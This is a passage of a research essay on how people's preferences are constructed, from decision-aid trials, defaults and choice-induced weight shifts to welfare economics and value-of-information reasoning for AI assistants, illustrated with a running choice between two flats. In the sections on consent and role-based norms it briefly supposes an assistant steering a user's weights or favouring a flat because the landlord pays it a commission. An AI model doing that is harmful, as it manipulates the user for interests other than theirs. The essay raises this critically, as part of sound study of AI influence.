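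*Clarifying Values* (Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 articles on randomised trials of 43 such exercises. Patients in the comparison groups had no exercise, or only information and general encouragement to think about what mattered to them. In the 11 studies with suitable data, the exercises reduced the share of people whose choice conflicted with their stated values by 4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2 to 6). The exercises also reduced decisional conflict, a questionnaire score for how uncertain, uninformed or unsupported people feel about a decision. The reduction was 0.20 standard deviations, which researchers usually call small.

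Only about half of the trials involved people facing the decision in real life, and some pooled results varied widely between studies. Multicriteria decision analysis improved the fit between choices and values more than other methods did, but the methods did not clearly differ in their effect on decisional conflict.

Better fit and less conflict do not always go together. In a set of experiments from 2020 that the review covers, people imagined choosing between two operations for colon cancer. Both pros-and-cons lists and rating scales made them feel less conflicted without making their choices fit their values better. Dividing a budget of points among the attributes improved both. In *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid* (Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues, 2024), an exercise that tailored each question to the patient's earlier answers improved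 fit, but patients felt no clearer about their values and no less conflicted. So a user who says "that really helped" after a session with an assistant may not have made a better choice.

Measuring how well a choice fits a person's stated values also has a weakness, because the exercise may produce those values. If a user fills in a rent and takes flat A, the choice fits the stated weight, but it would have fitted just as well if the same user had filled in a commute and taken flat B. Multicriteria decision analysis shows people which option matches their answers, so some of its advantage in fit may come from people following the recommendation.

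Several exercises changed what people did. Among 742 pregnant women who had already had a caesarean, those who used a decision analysis were more likely to have a vaginal birth. In a trial with 894 women who had heavy menstrual bleeding, a structured discussion of what mattered to them reduced the use of a more invasive treatment, while information alone had no effect on treatment choices. But in two trials on colorectal cancer screening, a series of choices between imaginary tests affected which feature of a test people called most important, but not whether they intended to be screened.

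These changes are hard to interpret. An exercise that only helped people find their own values should move them in different directions, because their values differ. In a trial on prostate cancer screening, screening rose among African American men and fell among white men, which is close to this pattern. When nearly everyone moves the same way, the exercise may have corrected a common misunderstanding, or it may have made one side of the decision easier to think about.

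Regret fell in a trial with 743 people newly diagnosed with prostate cancer, but not in one with 374 women with abnormal uterine bleeding or another with 710 pregnant women considering prenatal tests. Even a clear reduction would not by itself show that people had made better choices. Slovic suggests that working out a strong rationale for a decision could protect a patient from regret, so the patient might feel better about a choice because they could defend it, whether or not it was a good one.

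Feeling worse isn't a reliable sign that the help failed, either. In a trial of 99 people with advanced gastrointestinal cancer, open discussion improved communication about future care but also increased distress. People who have avoided a painful tradeoff may well be upset when they consider it.

### Defaults

A default is the option that applies unless a person changes it. It can alter people's choices even though it gives them no reason to choose differently, so it is a useful test of how firmly they hold their preferences. *Structuring healthcare advance directives*, a study of Chinese patients with advanced cancer, tested defaults in advance directives, the forms on which people record the care they want if they become unable to decide. One form preselected comfort care and another preselected life-extending treatment. Each had a comparison form with no default.

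| Form | Share choosing life extension |
|---|---|
| Comfort care preselected | 32.6% |
| Comparison form for comfort care | 58.1% |
| Life extension preselected | 66.0% |
| Comparison form for life extension | 37.2% |

The share choosing comfort care was 32.6% when the form preselected it and 16.3% on its comparison form. The researchers conclude that these patients had no deep preferences about treatment. The defaults probably mattered, but the two comparison forms, neither of which had a default, also differed from each other by 21 points, so chance or some other feature of the forms must explain part of the variation. Almost a third of the patients whose form preselected comfort care chose life extension instead, which suggests that some of them did have a firm view.

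A default can also work as advice, since patients may assume that the hospital preselected the option it recommends. Telling patients about the default and letting them choose again can help show whether it steered them. If many switch, the default probably steered their first choice. If few switch, patients may endorse their original choice, or they may have grown attached to it after making it.

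A form can steer choices even without a default. Hodges, Stoyanova and Galizzi (2023) note in *End-of-Life Preferences* that people in the UK typically complete a decision to refuse treatment, while American forms offer a choice between comfort-oriented and life-prolonging care. A patient who wants comfort care can select it on an American form but has to refuse treatment on the UK one.

### Weights that follow the choice

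People who have just made a choice tend to find reasons for it, and the weights they give to different features change too. In *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction*, Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak (2004) asked 80 students to rate features of jobs and then choose between two imaginary offers. One offer had a short commute and a private office, while the other had better pay and more holiday. These offers were nearly the same as those in the later study of how long constructed preferences last. The researchers also put one job in a lively part of town and the other in a dull industrial area, and varied which job got the better location.

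Location largely decided the choice. When the job with the short commute was in the lively area, 92% of students took it, but when it was in the industrial area, 72% took the other job. The students' views of the other attributes then moved to support whichever job they had chosen. Before seeing the offers, students who later chose different jobs gave commuting about the same importance as each other, and likewise office space. Afterwards, those who had taken the job with the short commute and private office gave both attributes more weight than the others did. The importance of salary did not shift reliably.

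A shop or restaurant near the office has little to do with how much a private office is worth, so the students had not simply learned something relevant. The same could happen with the flats. If an assistant mentions a good café below flat B, the user may lean towards flat B and then say that commuting time matters a lot, and the assistant would record a weight that the café had helped to produce.

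A second experiment tested whether people's preferences shift before they commit to a choice. The researchers told another 80 students that a takeover might eliminate one of the jobs, so they should wait before deciding. Students who later took the better-paid job had already begun to rate the attributes in its favour. Those who later took the other job showed no reliable shift at that stage, so the evidence for an early shift comes only from students who chose the better-paid job. Still, if an assistant asks for weights halfway through a comparison, the answers may already favour the option the person will choose.

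These shifts are mostly short-lived. In the 2008 study by Simon and colleagues, the gap in importance between attributes for and against the chosen job had mostly closed after a week, mainly because the favourable attributes lost importance. The unfavourable ones hardly recovered. The researchers expect shifts to last longer when attributes are unfamiliar or when people keep revisiting the decision, as a driver might who regrets their choice of car whenever they fill the tank.

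A user who has just picked a flat is a poor judge of whether a structured session helped. Simon and colleagues suggest that people often decide while their chosen option looks better than it will later, which may be why shops offer warranties and matching products straight after a sale. Values that researchers measure just after a choice will therefore seem to fit it too well, and regret may appear only once this shift has faded.

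### Practice and the first framing

One choice may have only a passing effect, but repeated choices could settle a preference. Hoeffler and Ariely tested this with something nobody had preferences about, a set of annoying noises that differed in loudness, length and the number of points they earned. The points counted towards pay. The 84 students were in four groups:

- One group read descriptions of the noises.
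- Another read the descriptions and heard the noises.
- A third made easy choices, in which one noise earned more points and was otherwise identical to the other.
- A fourth made hard choices that involved real tradeoffs.

All four groups then made 45 choices between new noises and finally divided 100 points among them to show which they preferred. The researchers counted how often a choice conflicted with these ratings. Over all 45 choices, the groups did not differ significantly, but three became more consistent as they went along. In the group that had only heard the noises, for example, the share of conflicting choices fell from 35% to 21%. The group that had started with hard choices showed no such trend, which Hoeffler and Ariely take as a sign that its preferences had already settled.

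Confidence followed the opposite pattern. Students who had started with easy choices were the most confident in their preferences, and those who had started with hard choices were the least confident. The easy choices may have made students think they knew what they wanted, when they had only learned to recognise a better deal. Similarly, asking the user to choose between otherwise identical flats at $1,400 and $1,480 would build confidence without revealing how much they value their time. Choosing between flats A and B would be less pleasant but better practice.

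Two further studies used ordinary products. In one, with 182 students, those who chose between two products gave somewhat narrower ranges for the importance of each attribute than those who only read about the products, but the difference was just short of statistical significance. In the other, 39 students made 12 choices, each among three microwave ovens, and then rated all the ovens. Their choices conflicted with their ratings 60% of the time in the first half and 49% in the second. Random choices would have conflicted about 67% of the time, so practice helped, but the students were still far from consistent.

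Hoeffler and Ariely measured consistency by comparing choices with ratings collected at the end of each experiment. Later choices would match those ratings more often whether people were discovering what they liked or getting used to an arbitrary way of choosing. The student participants practised on the same kind of choice they were later tested on, so the experiments cannot distinguish these explanations.

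A better test would vary the first question. Among people looking for a flat, half could practise by filling in rents and half by filling in commutes. A month later, everyone would answer both kinds of question. If the two groups had started with average weights of 0.6 and 0.5 and both ended near 0.55, practice would have reduced the effect of the wording. If they stayed at 0.6 and 0.5, practice would have fixed each group's weight at the value its first question produced. Each user's answers would then look stable, but their choice of flat would still depend on which group they were in.

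Evidence is mixed on how much the first framing of a question affects later answers. Arbitrary first numbers shaped people's later valuations, but making many choices between bets did not bring their valuations into line with those choices. An assistant should therefore not treat a user's consistent answers to one kind of question as proof that the question didn't influence them.

### Training people to fit the model

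Researchers who train AI systems on human judgements have begun to change people's answers on purpose. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two examples of an AI system's behaviour, and an algorithm infers from their preferences what the system should aim for. The algorithm needs an assumption about how people turn their goals into preferences. Researchers usually try to make that assumption more realistic, but Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to get people to express preferences more in the way the algorithm assumes.

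Participants compared a vehicle's short routes across a grid. Each move subtracted a point, each coin added one, and reaching the goal added 50. One model assumes that people prefer the route that has collected more points so far. Another assumes that they prefer the route with the better decisions, even if the points come later. The models predict different choices when one vehicle picks up a coin while driving away from the goal and another drives straight to the goal.

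The researchers tried three ways of moving people towards one of the models:

| Intervention | People per group | Effect on preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the figure that the model uses | 39 to 43 | Clear shift towards either model |
| Training people to follow the model | 10 | Clear shift towards either model |
| Changing the question | 9 | Small shift, significant only for points so far |

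In the last of these, the neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" The alternatives asked which path had better immediate outcomes or reflected better decision-making. With nine people in each group, a few unusual participants could have produced an effect this small. A further experiment added chance to the vehicle's movements and asked, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" The researchers meant this question to favour a model based on expected outcomes, but it significantly shifted answers towards the model based on good decisions.

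Answers that fit a model better usually helped the algorithm learn a useful goal. In one case, training people to count the points earned so far made their answers fit the corresponding model much better, yet the algorithm learned a worse goal from them than from untrained people's answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to a technical difficulty in working out the goal from that kind of answer. Whatever the cause, answers that fit a model more closely can still be less useful for finding out what people are aiming for.

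The researchers could detect this failure because they had set the scoring rules and taught them to everyone. They say their method changes how people express a goal but not the goal itself. Nobody can check whether that holds for the user choosing a flat. If the user minds a long commute less when the rent is low, training could still lead them to give answers that fit the additive model. Their answers would become more consistent but would no longer show that how much they mind the commute depends on the rent.

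### Consent when no question is neutral

Doctors faced this problem before the designers of AI assistants did. In medicine, consent is supposed to separate helping people from imposing on them. MacLean (2006), in *Informed Consent and the Construction of Values*, calls it a fundamental part of moral justification, since it separates life-saving surgery from an assault with a deadly weapon. Slovic summarises an earlier, unpublished version of MacLean's argument, which begins with the move to shared decision-making. Patients once handed authority to their doctors, but now the doctor informs and advises, and the patient has the main responsibility. This respects the patient's autonomy and protects the doctor from the charge of imposing an unwanted treatment.

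That protection depends on the doctor's role being separate from the patient's. If patients form their preferences while the doctor informs them, frames the options and asks what they want, the doctor helps create the preference that is supposed to authorise the treatment. MacLean concludes that the usual defence of shared decision-making fails in that case. The doctor still has to help, and should do so, in Slovic's words, "consciously yet in a way that avoids domination". MacLean offers no simple rules for this, but thinks the conversation has to be more involved and interactive than usual.

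More conversation is not obviously safer, because each exchange is another chance to influence the patient. MacLean's argument is stronger as a criticism of treating a signature or a single answer as proof of consent. A user who picks flat B after one question about minutes has agreed to it, but that doesn't show the question was fair.

Kanwal and Tran take up the same problem for AI systems and propose limits on how a system may change a person's preferences. A system should not create lasting conflict between a person's immediate wants and deeper values, and the person should endorse the result when looking back. It should not make factual errors worse. When it is uncertain what the person wants, it should preserve their future options. It should also keep its influence within bounds, which Kanwal and Tran define by comparing the person's expected preferences under the system with those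 under a baseline. In terms of the user's weight on rent, the limits are:

|w(assistant) − w(baseline)| ≤ δ at every step

Sum of these differences over time ≤ B

Here δ limits how fast the assistant may shift the weight, and B limits the total shift. The difficulty is choosing the baseline. Suppose δ is 0.05, a question about dollars gives a weight of 0.6, and a question about minutes gives 0.5. If either question is the baseline, asking the other breaks the limit. If the baseline is 0.55, both questions are within the limit, yet one leads to flat A and the other to flat B, so even a small influence can decide a close choice.

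Kanwal and Tran accept that the right baseline depends on context. It might be minimal intervention in one setting and a human tutor in another. They reject neutrality as a goal because they think influence on preferences is unavoidable and not always bad. But someone still has to choose the baseline, and that choice can determine which question counts as steering.

Asking the person to judge the outcome afterwards doesn't solve the problem either, because they judge it with the preferences they have at the end, which the assistant may have helped to form. Someone who took flat A after the question about dollars and someone who took flat B after the question about minutes could both be content. The limit on factual errors is more robust because it needs no baseline preference. It rules out falsely telling the user that other tenants are about to take flat B, but it still allows true statements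 that favour one side, such as giving the extra rent by the year to make it look large.

Even if every way of asking has some influence, a careful doctor and a pushy salesman can differ in more than style. The influence is a problem only for one account of manipulation, which defines it as any departure from what the person would have wanted without influence. On another account, influence is manipulative if it depends on the person not noticing it. An analyst can explain that a swing question is meant to make the user think about the full range of rents, and the question will work just as well. A letting agent who shows three dreadful flats before flat B to make it look better is relying on the client not noticing the tactic.

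This test has limits. People may keep a choice after learning what influenced it because they have grown attached to it, so it is better to ask them again later. The helper's interests also matter. If the letting agent earns more from flat B, the user has reason to distrust even a question the agent explains openly.

An honest assistant with no stake in the outcome can pass both tests and still face the original difficulty. It can tell the user that asking them to fill in a rent favours flat A, while asking them to fill in a commute favours flat B. The user may still give the same conflicting answers after hearing this, because neither question relied on secrecy.

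## When a person's answers conflict, which should count?

Economists usually judge how well off people are by what they choose. This rule gives conflicting results for a user whose answers favour flat A when they fill in a rent but flat B when they fill in a commute. Behavioural welfare economists look for a better rule for such cases. Philosophers and AI researchers have their own proposals, which differ on whether the user has a preference to find.

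### Rankings that hold in every format

The most cautious rule is to act only on what the answers agree about. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, turn this into a definition. They describe each decision as a pair (X, d), where X is the set of options and d is an ancillary condition. An ancillary condition is a feature of the situation that may affect the choice but has no bearing on how good the options are, such as a default or the order of a list. An option x is unambiguously chosen over y, written x P* y, if:

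for every (X, d) in which x and y are both available, the person does not choose y

If a person's choices are consistent and never depend on d, P* is simply their ordinary preference ranking.

For the user choosing a flat, d is the format of the question. If the assistant treats each answer as an instruction to take the flat it favours, flat A wins when the question is in dollars but flat B wins when it is in minutes, so P* does not rank them. P* does rank flat A above a flat at $1,700 with a 40-minute commute. That flat costs $300 more than flat A and saves 10 minutes, or $30 for each minute saved. The user's answers imply that a minute is worth $10.67 or $16, depending on the format, so flat A wins in both and the assistant can drop the $1,700 flat.

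To decide which features of a choice are ancillary, Bernheim and Rangel suggest imagining that the person hands the decision to somebody else. A car's colour is the same whoever picks it, so it belongs to the option. The moment at which the person would have chosen does not carry over to the new chooser, so it is ancillary. The test suits an assistant well, because the user is in fact handing over the decision. If the assistant is picking a flat, the 20-minute train journey belongs to the option, while the question the user answered is ancillary because it has no effect on life there.

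P* never ranks options in a circle, however inconsistent the person's choices are, as long as the analyst knows what the person would choose from every finite set of options. It also never ranks another available option above one the person would choose. Bernheim and Rangel prove that no other rule with that property ranks more pairs. To rank flats A and B, an assistant must therefore discount one of the user's answers.

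The drawback is that adding another format can remove a ranking but can never create one. Bernheim and Rangel concede that if they counted every conceivable situation, choice might become "essentially useless as a normative guide". Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, object that the approach gives no information about people whose choices depend on the frame. The user probably didn't need help rejecting the $1,700 flat, but they did need help choosing between flats A and B, and P* leaves both on the list.

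Bernheim and Rangel propose discarding choices that people made while misunderstanding their options. They give the example of American visitors to the UK who look only to the left before stepping into the road, which doesn't mean they are indifferent to being hit by a car. The assistant could likewise discard an answer if the user had taken "20 minutes" to mean the round trip, but this user understood both questions.

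### The preference a person would have without error

Many behavioural economists treat the inconsistency itself as a sign of error, and try to work out what people would choose without it. Goldin and Reck show when data on a large group make this possible. In their example, an internet company asks customers for permission to use their data. Suppose 40% agree when they have to opt in, and 65% agree when they have to opt out. Goldin and Reck make four assumptions:

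- Frame separability: a customer's real preference does not depend on the default.
- Frame exogeneity: the default a customer sees is unrelated to how they would choose, as when the company assigns defaults at random.
- The consistency principle: customers who would choose the same option under both defaults prefer that option.
- Frame monotonicity: the default pulls everyone it affects in the same direction.

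Under frame monotonicity, anyone who goes against the default is consistent, meaning they would make the same choice under either default. Under the opt-in policy, 40% share their data, and under the opt-out policy, 35% refuse. So 75% of customers are consistent, and 40/75 of these, or about 53%, prefer to share. The other 25% follow whichever default they see. Depending on what they really want, between 40% and 65% of all customers prefer to share. Without frame monotonicity, the range widens to between 5% and 100%.

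Narrowing the range takes a further assumption about the inconsistent customers. Researchers could assume that these customers want the same things as consistent customers of similar age and education. They could also make some people more prone to follow the default, for example by having them memorise a ten-digit number first. Comparing their choices with other people's would then help researchers learn about those whose consistency this affects. Goldin and Reck applied their methods to a company pension plan and concluded that most employees preferred to join, but that those likely to leave within two years were more likely than others to prefer staying out.

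The user choosing a flat is like one of the 25%. If 53% of consistent renters with a similar job and income preferred flat B, the assistant's forecast for this user would be barely better than a coin toss. Even a figure of 90% would describe what similar people want, and this user has already shown that they differ from them in at least one way.

Consistent choices can also be mistaken. Goldin and Reck warn that their method will miss any bias that affects choices equally under every observed frame. A renter who underestimates how tiring a long commute is might pick flat A in both formats, and the method would count that as a true preference.

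Frame separability poses a deeper difficulty because it assumes that each person has a single preference. Goldin and Reck accept that someone who thinks inconsistent people have no relevant preference should stop at the 53% and draw no conclusion about the rest.

### Is there a rational chooser inside?

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that there may be no error-free preference to recover. They say that economists who correct people's choices to find one picture a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. In that picture, faults in the shell give the agent bad information or block its decisions, and correcting them would show what the agent wanted all along.

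Their main example is Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. They compare him with an imaginary SuperReasoner, who has the same feelings as Joe but perfect information, attention, reasoning and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how cake and fruit would affect his health and enjoyment. He may still be unable to work out which is better overall, because rational choice theory doesn't guarantee a formula for combining health and enjoyment. If he can't, and he feels drawn to the more prominent option, he breaks no rule of sound reasoning by taking it.

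If a rational person must rank every pair of options, SuperReasoner would have to make up a ranking of cake and fruit, perhaps arbitrarily. It would be hard to argue that Joe had this hidden ranking all along.

The argument allows for ordinary mistakes. Infante and colleagues accept that people make a mistake when confusing tariffs lead them to pay more than they need to for the same electricity. In that case, price is a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. An assistant could likewise correct a user who had overlooked a service charge on flat A.

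The weight on rent has no such standard. Infante and colleagues cite a 1990 experiment in which students valued a coffee mug at a median of $7.12 when selling it, but $3.12 when choosing between the mug and money. The gap looks irrational, but we can't tell from it whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. The same is true of the user's two weights, 0.6 and 0.5.

Defenders of corrected preferences have tried to justify them without assuming a hidden agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* bases them on structural rationality (whether a person's attitudes fit together) instead of procedural rationality (how well the person reasons). This avoids a doubtful claim about psychology. But for the user choosing a flat, a weight of 0.5, 0.55 or 0.6 would be equally coherent if the user applied it in both formats. Coherence therefore gives the user a reason to change at least one answer but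 doesn't determine which.

*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* distinguishes approaches by the principle they use to infer a person's welfare from their behaviour. Some assume that what is good for a person does not depend on context, while others assume consumer sovereignty, which defers to the person's own choices. The two principles conflict when applied to the user's answers. If the assistant accepts both answers, then which flat is better depends on the question, but if that can't depend on the question, the assistant has to set aside at least one answer.

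### Letting the person reflect

The user could decide which answer to set aside by thinking it over. Infante and colleagues describe a well-known case in which Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, did this with his own choices. The economist Maurice Allais had asked him to choose between gambles 1 and 2, and then between gambles 3 and 4. Savage later rewrote them as a lottery with 100 tickets:

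| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Savage had preferred gambles 1 and 4. But tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble he takes within a pair, and the other tickets offer the same choice in both pairs, so under his own theory he should have preferred either 1 and 3 or 2 and 4. Seeing this in the table reassured him that the theory was right, though he still felt drawn to his original choices.

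This is reflection at its best, because Savage found a reason he accepted. But the reason showed only that his two choices should match. Similarly, the user might agree that both answers should put the same price on a minute without knowing what that price should be. They might also leave both answers unchanged, as participants in Bayle and colleagues' experiment usually did when their choices broke their own rules.

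Some philosophers give authority to an idealised version of the person, who knows more and has thought for longer. Horne (2022), in *Too many cooks*, argues that a person has too many possible ideal selves for this approach to give a definite answer. For example, one ideal version of the user might have spent a year on a tight budget and another a year on crowded trains. Both would know more than the user does now, but they could still disagree about the flats.

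The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposes a much smaller step in *One-step hypothetical preferences*. An AI system would estimate how a person would judge something after a brief prompt, such as a friend's question or an email. It treats each imagined prompt as the first in a short period, perhaps a week, so that it estimates the person's initial reaction before other prompts have changed it. The system doesn't deliver the prompts, so it can't change the person's answers by asking.

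Somebody still has to choose the prompts, and Armstrong expects a person's reactions to conflict depending on how the prompts are phrased and timed. Asked whether the prompts reveal hidden preferences or force people to make a choice, he replied "a bit of both". He added that the contradictions are not random, so their pattern is informative. That is plausible for the flats, where the user seems to give more weight to whichever attribute they fill in.

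Armstrong then combines the reactions. He treats each one as a partial preference, which compares two situations in one respect and has a certain strength. The system groups similar partial preferences, puts them on a common scale and adds them up. Preferences about preferences, such as wanting to be less attached to money, can strengthen or weaken the others. *Full toy model for preference learning* applies the procedure to a simple agent with contradictory preferences and produces a single utility function.

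Armstrong argues that preferences are rarely completely opposed, so adding them up will usually find a compromise. This works best when the options can be mixed, but the user can't rent a flat halfway between A and B. If s is the share of influence that the dollar answer gets, the combined weight on rent is:

w = 0.6s + 0.5(1 − s) = 0.5 + 0.1s

Flat A wins if s is above about 45%, and flat B wins if it is below. The result, like any average of the user's answers, can depend on how many prompts of each kind the system happens to include.

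The user could help set s by saying which answer they identify with. For example, they might say they want to be someone who protects their evenings, which would favour the answer in minutes. Bernheim and Rangel consider letting such higher-level choices settle conflicts, but reject the idea. People also make a choice between two choices under particular conditions, so giving it priority needs a justification. If a still higher choice is the justification, that choice needs one too, and so on with no natural end.

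Joe's regrets may also depend on his situation. The philosopher Daniel Hausman suggested that Joe's regret about eating sweets shows that health matters more to him. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) reply in *'On the Econ within'* that Joe may regret the cake when he is looking in the mirror, but if he had arrived at the cafeteria with too little money for the cake, he might have regretted having to eat the fruit. Asking Joe which situation shows his true self doesn't help if that answer also depends on where he is.

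A higher-level answer therefore has no automatic authority, but it can still be useful evidence. If the user said on different days, and however the question was worded, that they wanted to protect their evenings, the assistant would have an answer more stable than 0.6 and 0.5. It would then have a reason to favour flat B, though the user could still overrule it.

### Goals without a common scale

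The philosopher Isaac Levi argued in *Hard Choices* (1986) that a rational person may have to act before resolving a conflict between their values. They should keep open every weighting of those values, including compromises, that they have no grounds to reject. An option is admissible if it is best under at least one of these weightings. Flats A and B are both admissible, so the user may take either. They may also use a further consideration to decide, such as which lease is less risky, without treating it as an answer to how much a minute is worth.

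Levi's test can exclude options that pairwise comparisons leave open. Suppose a third flat costs $1,600 and has a 36-minute commute:

| Weight on rent | Flat A | Flat B | Third flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.530 | 0.470 | 0.492 |
| 0.545 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.491 |
| 0.5 | 0.475 | 0.525 | 0.490 |

The third flat beats flat B at a weight of 0.6 and flat A at a weight of 0.5. If the user compared the flats two at a time in each format, Bernheim and Rangel's rule would keep all three. Levi would exclude the third flat because it is not the best at any weight in the range. Some users would want it because it is never far behind the best across that range.

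Ruth Chang, in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), argues that two options can be comparable even if neither is better and they are not equal. She calls such options "on a par". One of her arguments starts with Mozart and a very bad painter, who is clearly less creative. It then considers slightly better painters, one after another, up to Michelangelo. If one painter can be compared with Mozart, it seems a slightly better one can be too, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable. But neither seems more creative, and they don't seem equal either, because a slightly more creative Mozart would not clearly surpass Michelangelo.

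We can construct a similar series with the flats. A flat at $1,800 with a 50-minute commute is clearly worse than flat A, and cutting its commute a minute at a time eventually turns it into flat B. Critics reply that arguments from small steps are unreliable. Removing one grain never seems to stop a heap of sand from being a heap, but removing enough grains does. The philosopher John Broome suggests that such cases may instead arise because "better than" is vague.

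The dispute affects what the user can do next. In later work, Chang argues that when options are on a par, people can create a reason to choose one by committing to it. A user who resolves to be home for dinner every night would then have a new reason to take flat B. If Chang is right, an assistant cannot make this commitment for the user. If the flats are merely hard to compare, more thought or better information might still show which is better.

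Letting the user choose either flat can also lose them money over a series of choices. Suppose the user gives up flat A for flat B, and later gives up flat B for a flat just like A that costs $1,410 a month. At weights from 0.5 to 0.6, neither swap is clearly wrong, but the user ends up paying $10 a month more for an equivalent flat. The assistant could prevent this by remembering which flats the user has already given up. It could also refuse any swap unless the new flat is at least as good at every weight, but then the outcome would depend heavily on which flat the user started with.

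### What a good assistant would do

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that AI systems should not aim to satisfy preferences. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and may have no common scale for those values. Learning a single score from people's choices can work for narrow tasks in which people are willing to put their values on one scale. But the preferences of a general-purpose assistant's users change with context. For such an assistant, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose norms suited to its role, like those of a good doctor, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on.

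In the case of the flats, norms of this kind could forbid the assistant to sign a lease based on one answer, or to favour flat B because the landlord pays a commission. They could also require it to tell the user that the two answers point to different flats. None of these duties depends on what the user's true weight is, or on whether there is one, so the assistant would know much of what it should do even if Infante and colleagues are right about preferences.

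But these duties don't determine which flat the assistant should choose. A more specific norm could, such as taking the cheaper option whenever a user's answers conflict. The assistant would then choose flat A, but whoever wrote the norm would have decided how to trade money against time for every user with conflicting answers, including those who care most about their evenings. Tenants, landlords and the companies that run assistants would probably want different rules. Even if they agreed on a rule, which might make it fair, it wouldn't necessarily reflect what this user values.

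For a choice like this one, role-based norms mainly determine who decides. How much authority they give the assistant should depend on its role. A trustee who rents a home for someone who can't choose needs a rule for close cases because nobody else can make the decision, whereas an assistant can usually return the choice to its user.

If the user replies, "Just pick one," the assistant has permission to decide but still has no tradeoff weight to base the decision on. On Levi's view, it may choose either flat. An honest assistant would add that the user's answers could also have supported the other one.

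## When should an assistant ask, and what can a question achieve?

An assistant that doesn't know how its user trades rent against commuting time can ask before it picks a flat or hands back the choice. The answer is useful to the assistant only if it could change what the assistant does next. Decision theorists measure this usefulness by the value of information, the expected gain in the quality of a decision from learning an answer before acting:

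Value of a question = expected value of the best choice after the answer − expected value of the best choice now

The assistant should ask if this value is greater than the cost of the question to the user.

### What an answer about the flats is worth

Suppose the assistant believes that the user's weight on rent is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.5.

| | Value if w = 0.6 | Value if w = 0.5 | Average |
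|---|---|---|---|
| Flat A | 0.53 | 0.475 | 0.5025 |
| Flat B | 0.47 | 0.525 | 0.4975 |
| Whichever flat is better | 0.53 | 0.525 | 0.5275 |

If the assistant acts now, it should take flat A, for an expected value of 0.5025. A reliable answer would let it take flat A if the weight is 0.6 and flat B if it is 0.5, which raises the expected value to 0.5275. Asking therefore adds 0.025, before subtracting the burden of the question.

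Uncertainty alone does not make a question valuable. If the weight were equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.9, the assistant would know less about the user, but flat A would be the better choice either way, so the answer would have no value.

Real answers are not fully reliable. Suppose the answer matches the user's weight with probability r, whichever weight the user has. If the assistant follows the answer, the question is worth 0.055r − 0.03. This is 0.014 when r is 0.8 and zero when r is about 0.55. Below that, the assistant would do better to ignore the answer and take flat A.

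Now suppose that the wording alone fixes the answer, so that a question in dollars always produces 0.6 and a question in minutes always produces 0.5. The assistant can predict the answer without asking, so asking has no value. Trusting the answer anyway could do harm, because after a question in minutes the assistant would switch to flat B, and the expected value would fall from 0.5025 to 0.4975.

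That calculation still assumes the user already has one of the two weights. If the user has no weight until a question produces one, the averages in the table don't estimate anything.

The averages also assume a common scale, on which 0.53 at one weight and 0.525 at another are amounts of the same thing. The user's answers don't establish this, because a weight only determines how the flats compare with each other at that weight. Other scales are just as defensible. In dollars, flat A is better by $80 a month at a weight of 0.6, and flat B is better by $80 at a weight of 0.5, so the flats tie before the question and a reliable answer is worth $40 a month. In minutes of commuting, flat A is better by 7.5 at 0.6 and flat B by 5 at 0.5, so flat A has a clear lead and the answer is worth 2.5 minutes. A quick question looks worthwhile on all three scales, but how strongly the assistant should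 favour flat A if it can't ask depends on the scale.

People roughly follow this logic when deciding whether to ask. *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) models that decision by expected regret, which is how much a person stands to lose by acting now instead of with full information. For the flats, taking flat A has a 50% chance of losing 0.05, so the expected regret is the same 0.025. In one experiment, 125 people imagined situations such as tending a bar when a customer asks what drinks there are. They could list every drink, list only one kind, or ask what the customer wanted. Not knowing the customer's taste made them more likely to ask, but only when the full list was long.

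In a second experiment, people rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to ask before following an instruction. Ambiguity raised the rating by about 20 points. Making a mistake more serious, such as breaking down the wrong door instead of opening the wrong cabinet, raised it by only about 4. Having three possible cabinets instead of two made no difference. An assistant that copied human habits would therefore be more likely to ask when an instruction was ambiguous, but only slightly more likely to ask when a mistake would be more serious.

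### How an assistant can estimate the value of asking

Researchers used the value of information to choose questions long before language models. *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (2012) tested the idea on simulated customers renting a car, a problem with 26 variables. It reports that the estimated value of asking another question fell to zero after 20 to 30 questions on average, at which point the system had no reason to continue.

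Language models make it possible to do this in ordinary conversation. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, introduce a method called REVOIR, which goes through these steps at each turn:

1. **Form a belief about the user's intent.** A language model proposes several intents that would explain the conversation so far, and scores how well each one fits. For the flats, these might be "wants to save as much as possible" and "wants evenings at home".
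2. **Estimate the value of acting now.** The model proposes actions and scores each from 0 to 1 against every intent. REVOIR averages the scores, giving more weight to likelier intents, and keeps the best action.
3. **Estimate the value of asking.** The model proposes questions. For each question, it simulates the answers that users with different intents would give, updates the belief after each answer and finds the best action. REVOIR averages the results and subtracts the cost to the user of reading and replying.
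4. **Ask or act.** REVOIR asks the best question if asking has the higher value. Otherwise it acts.

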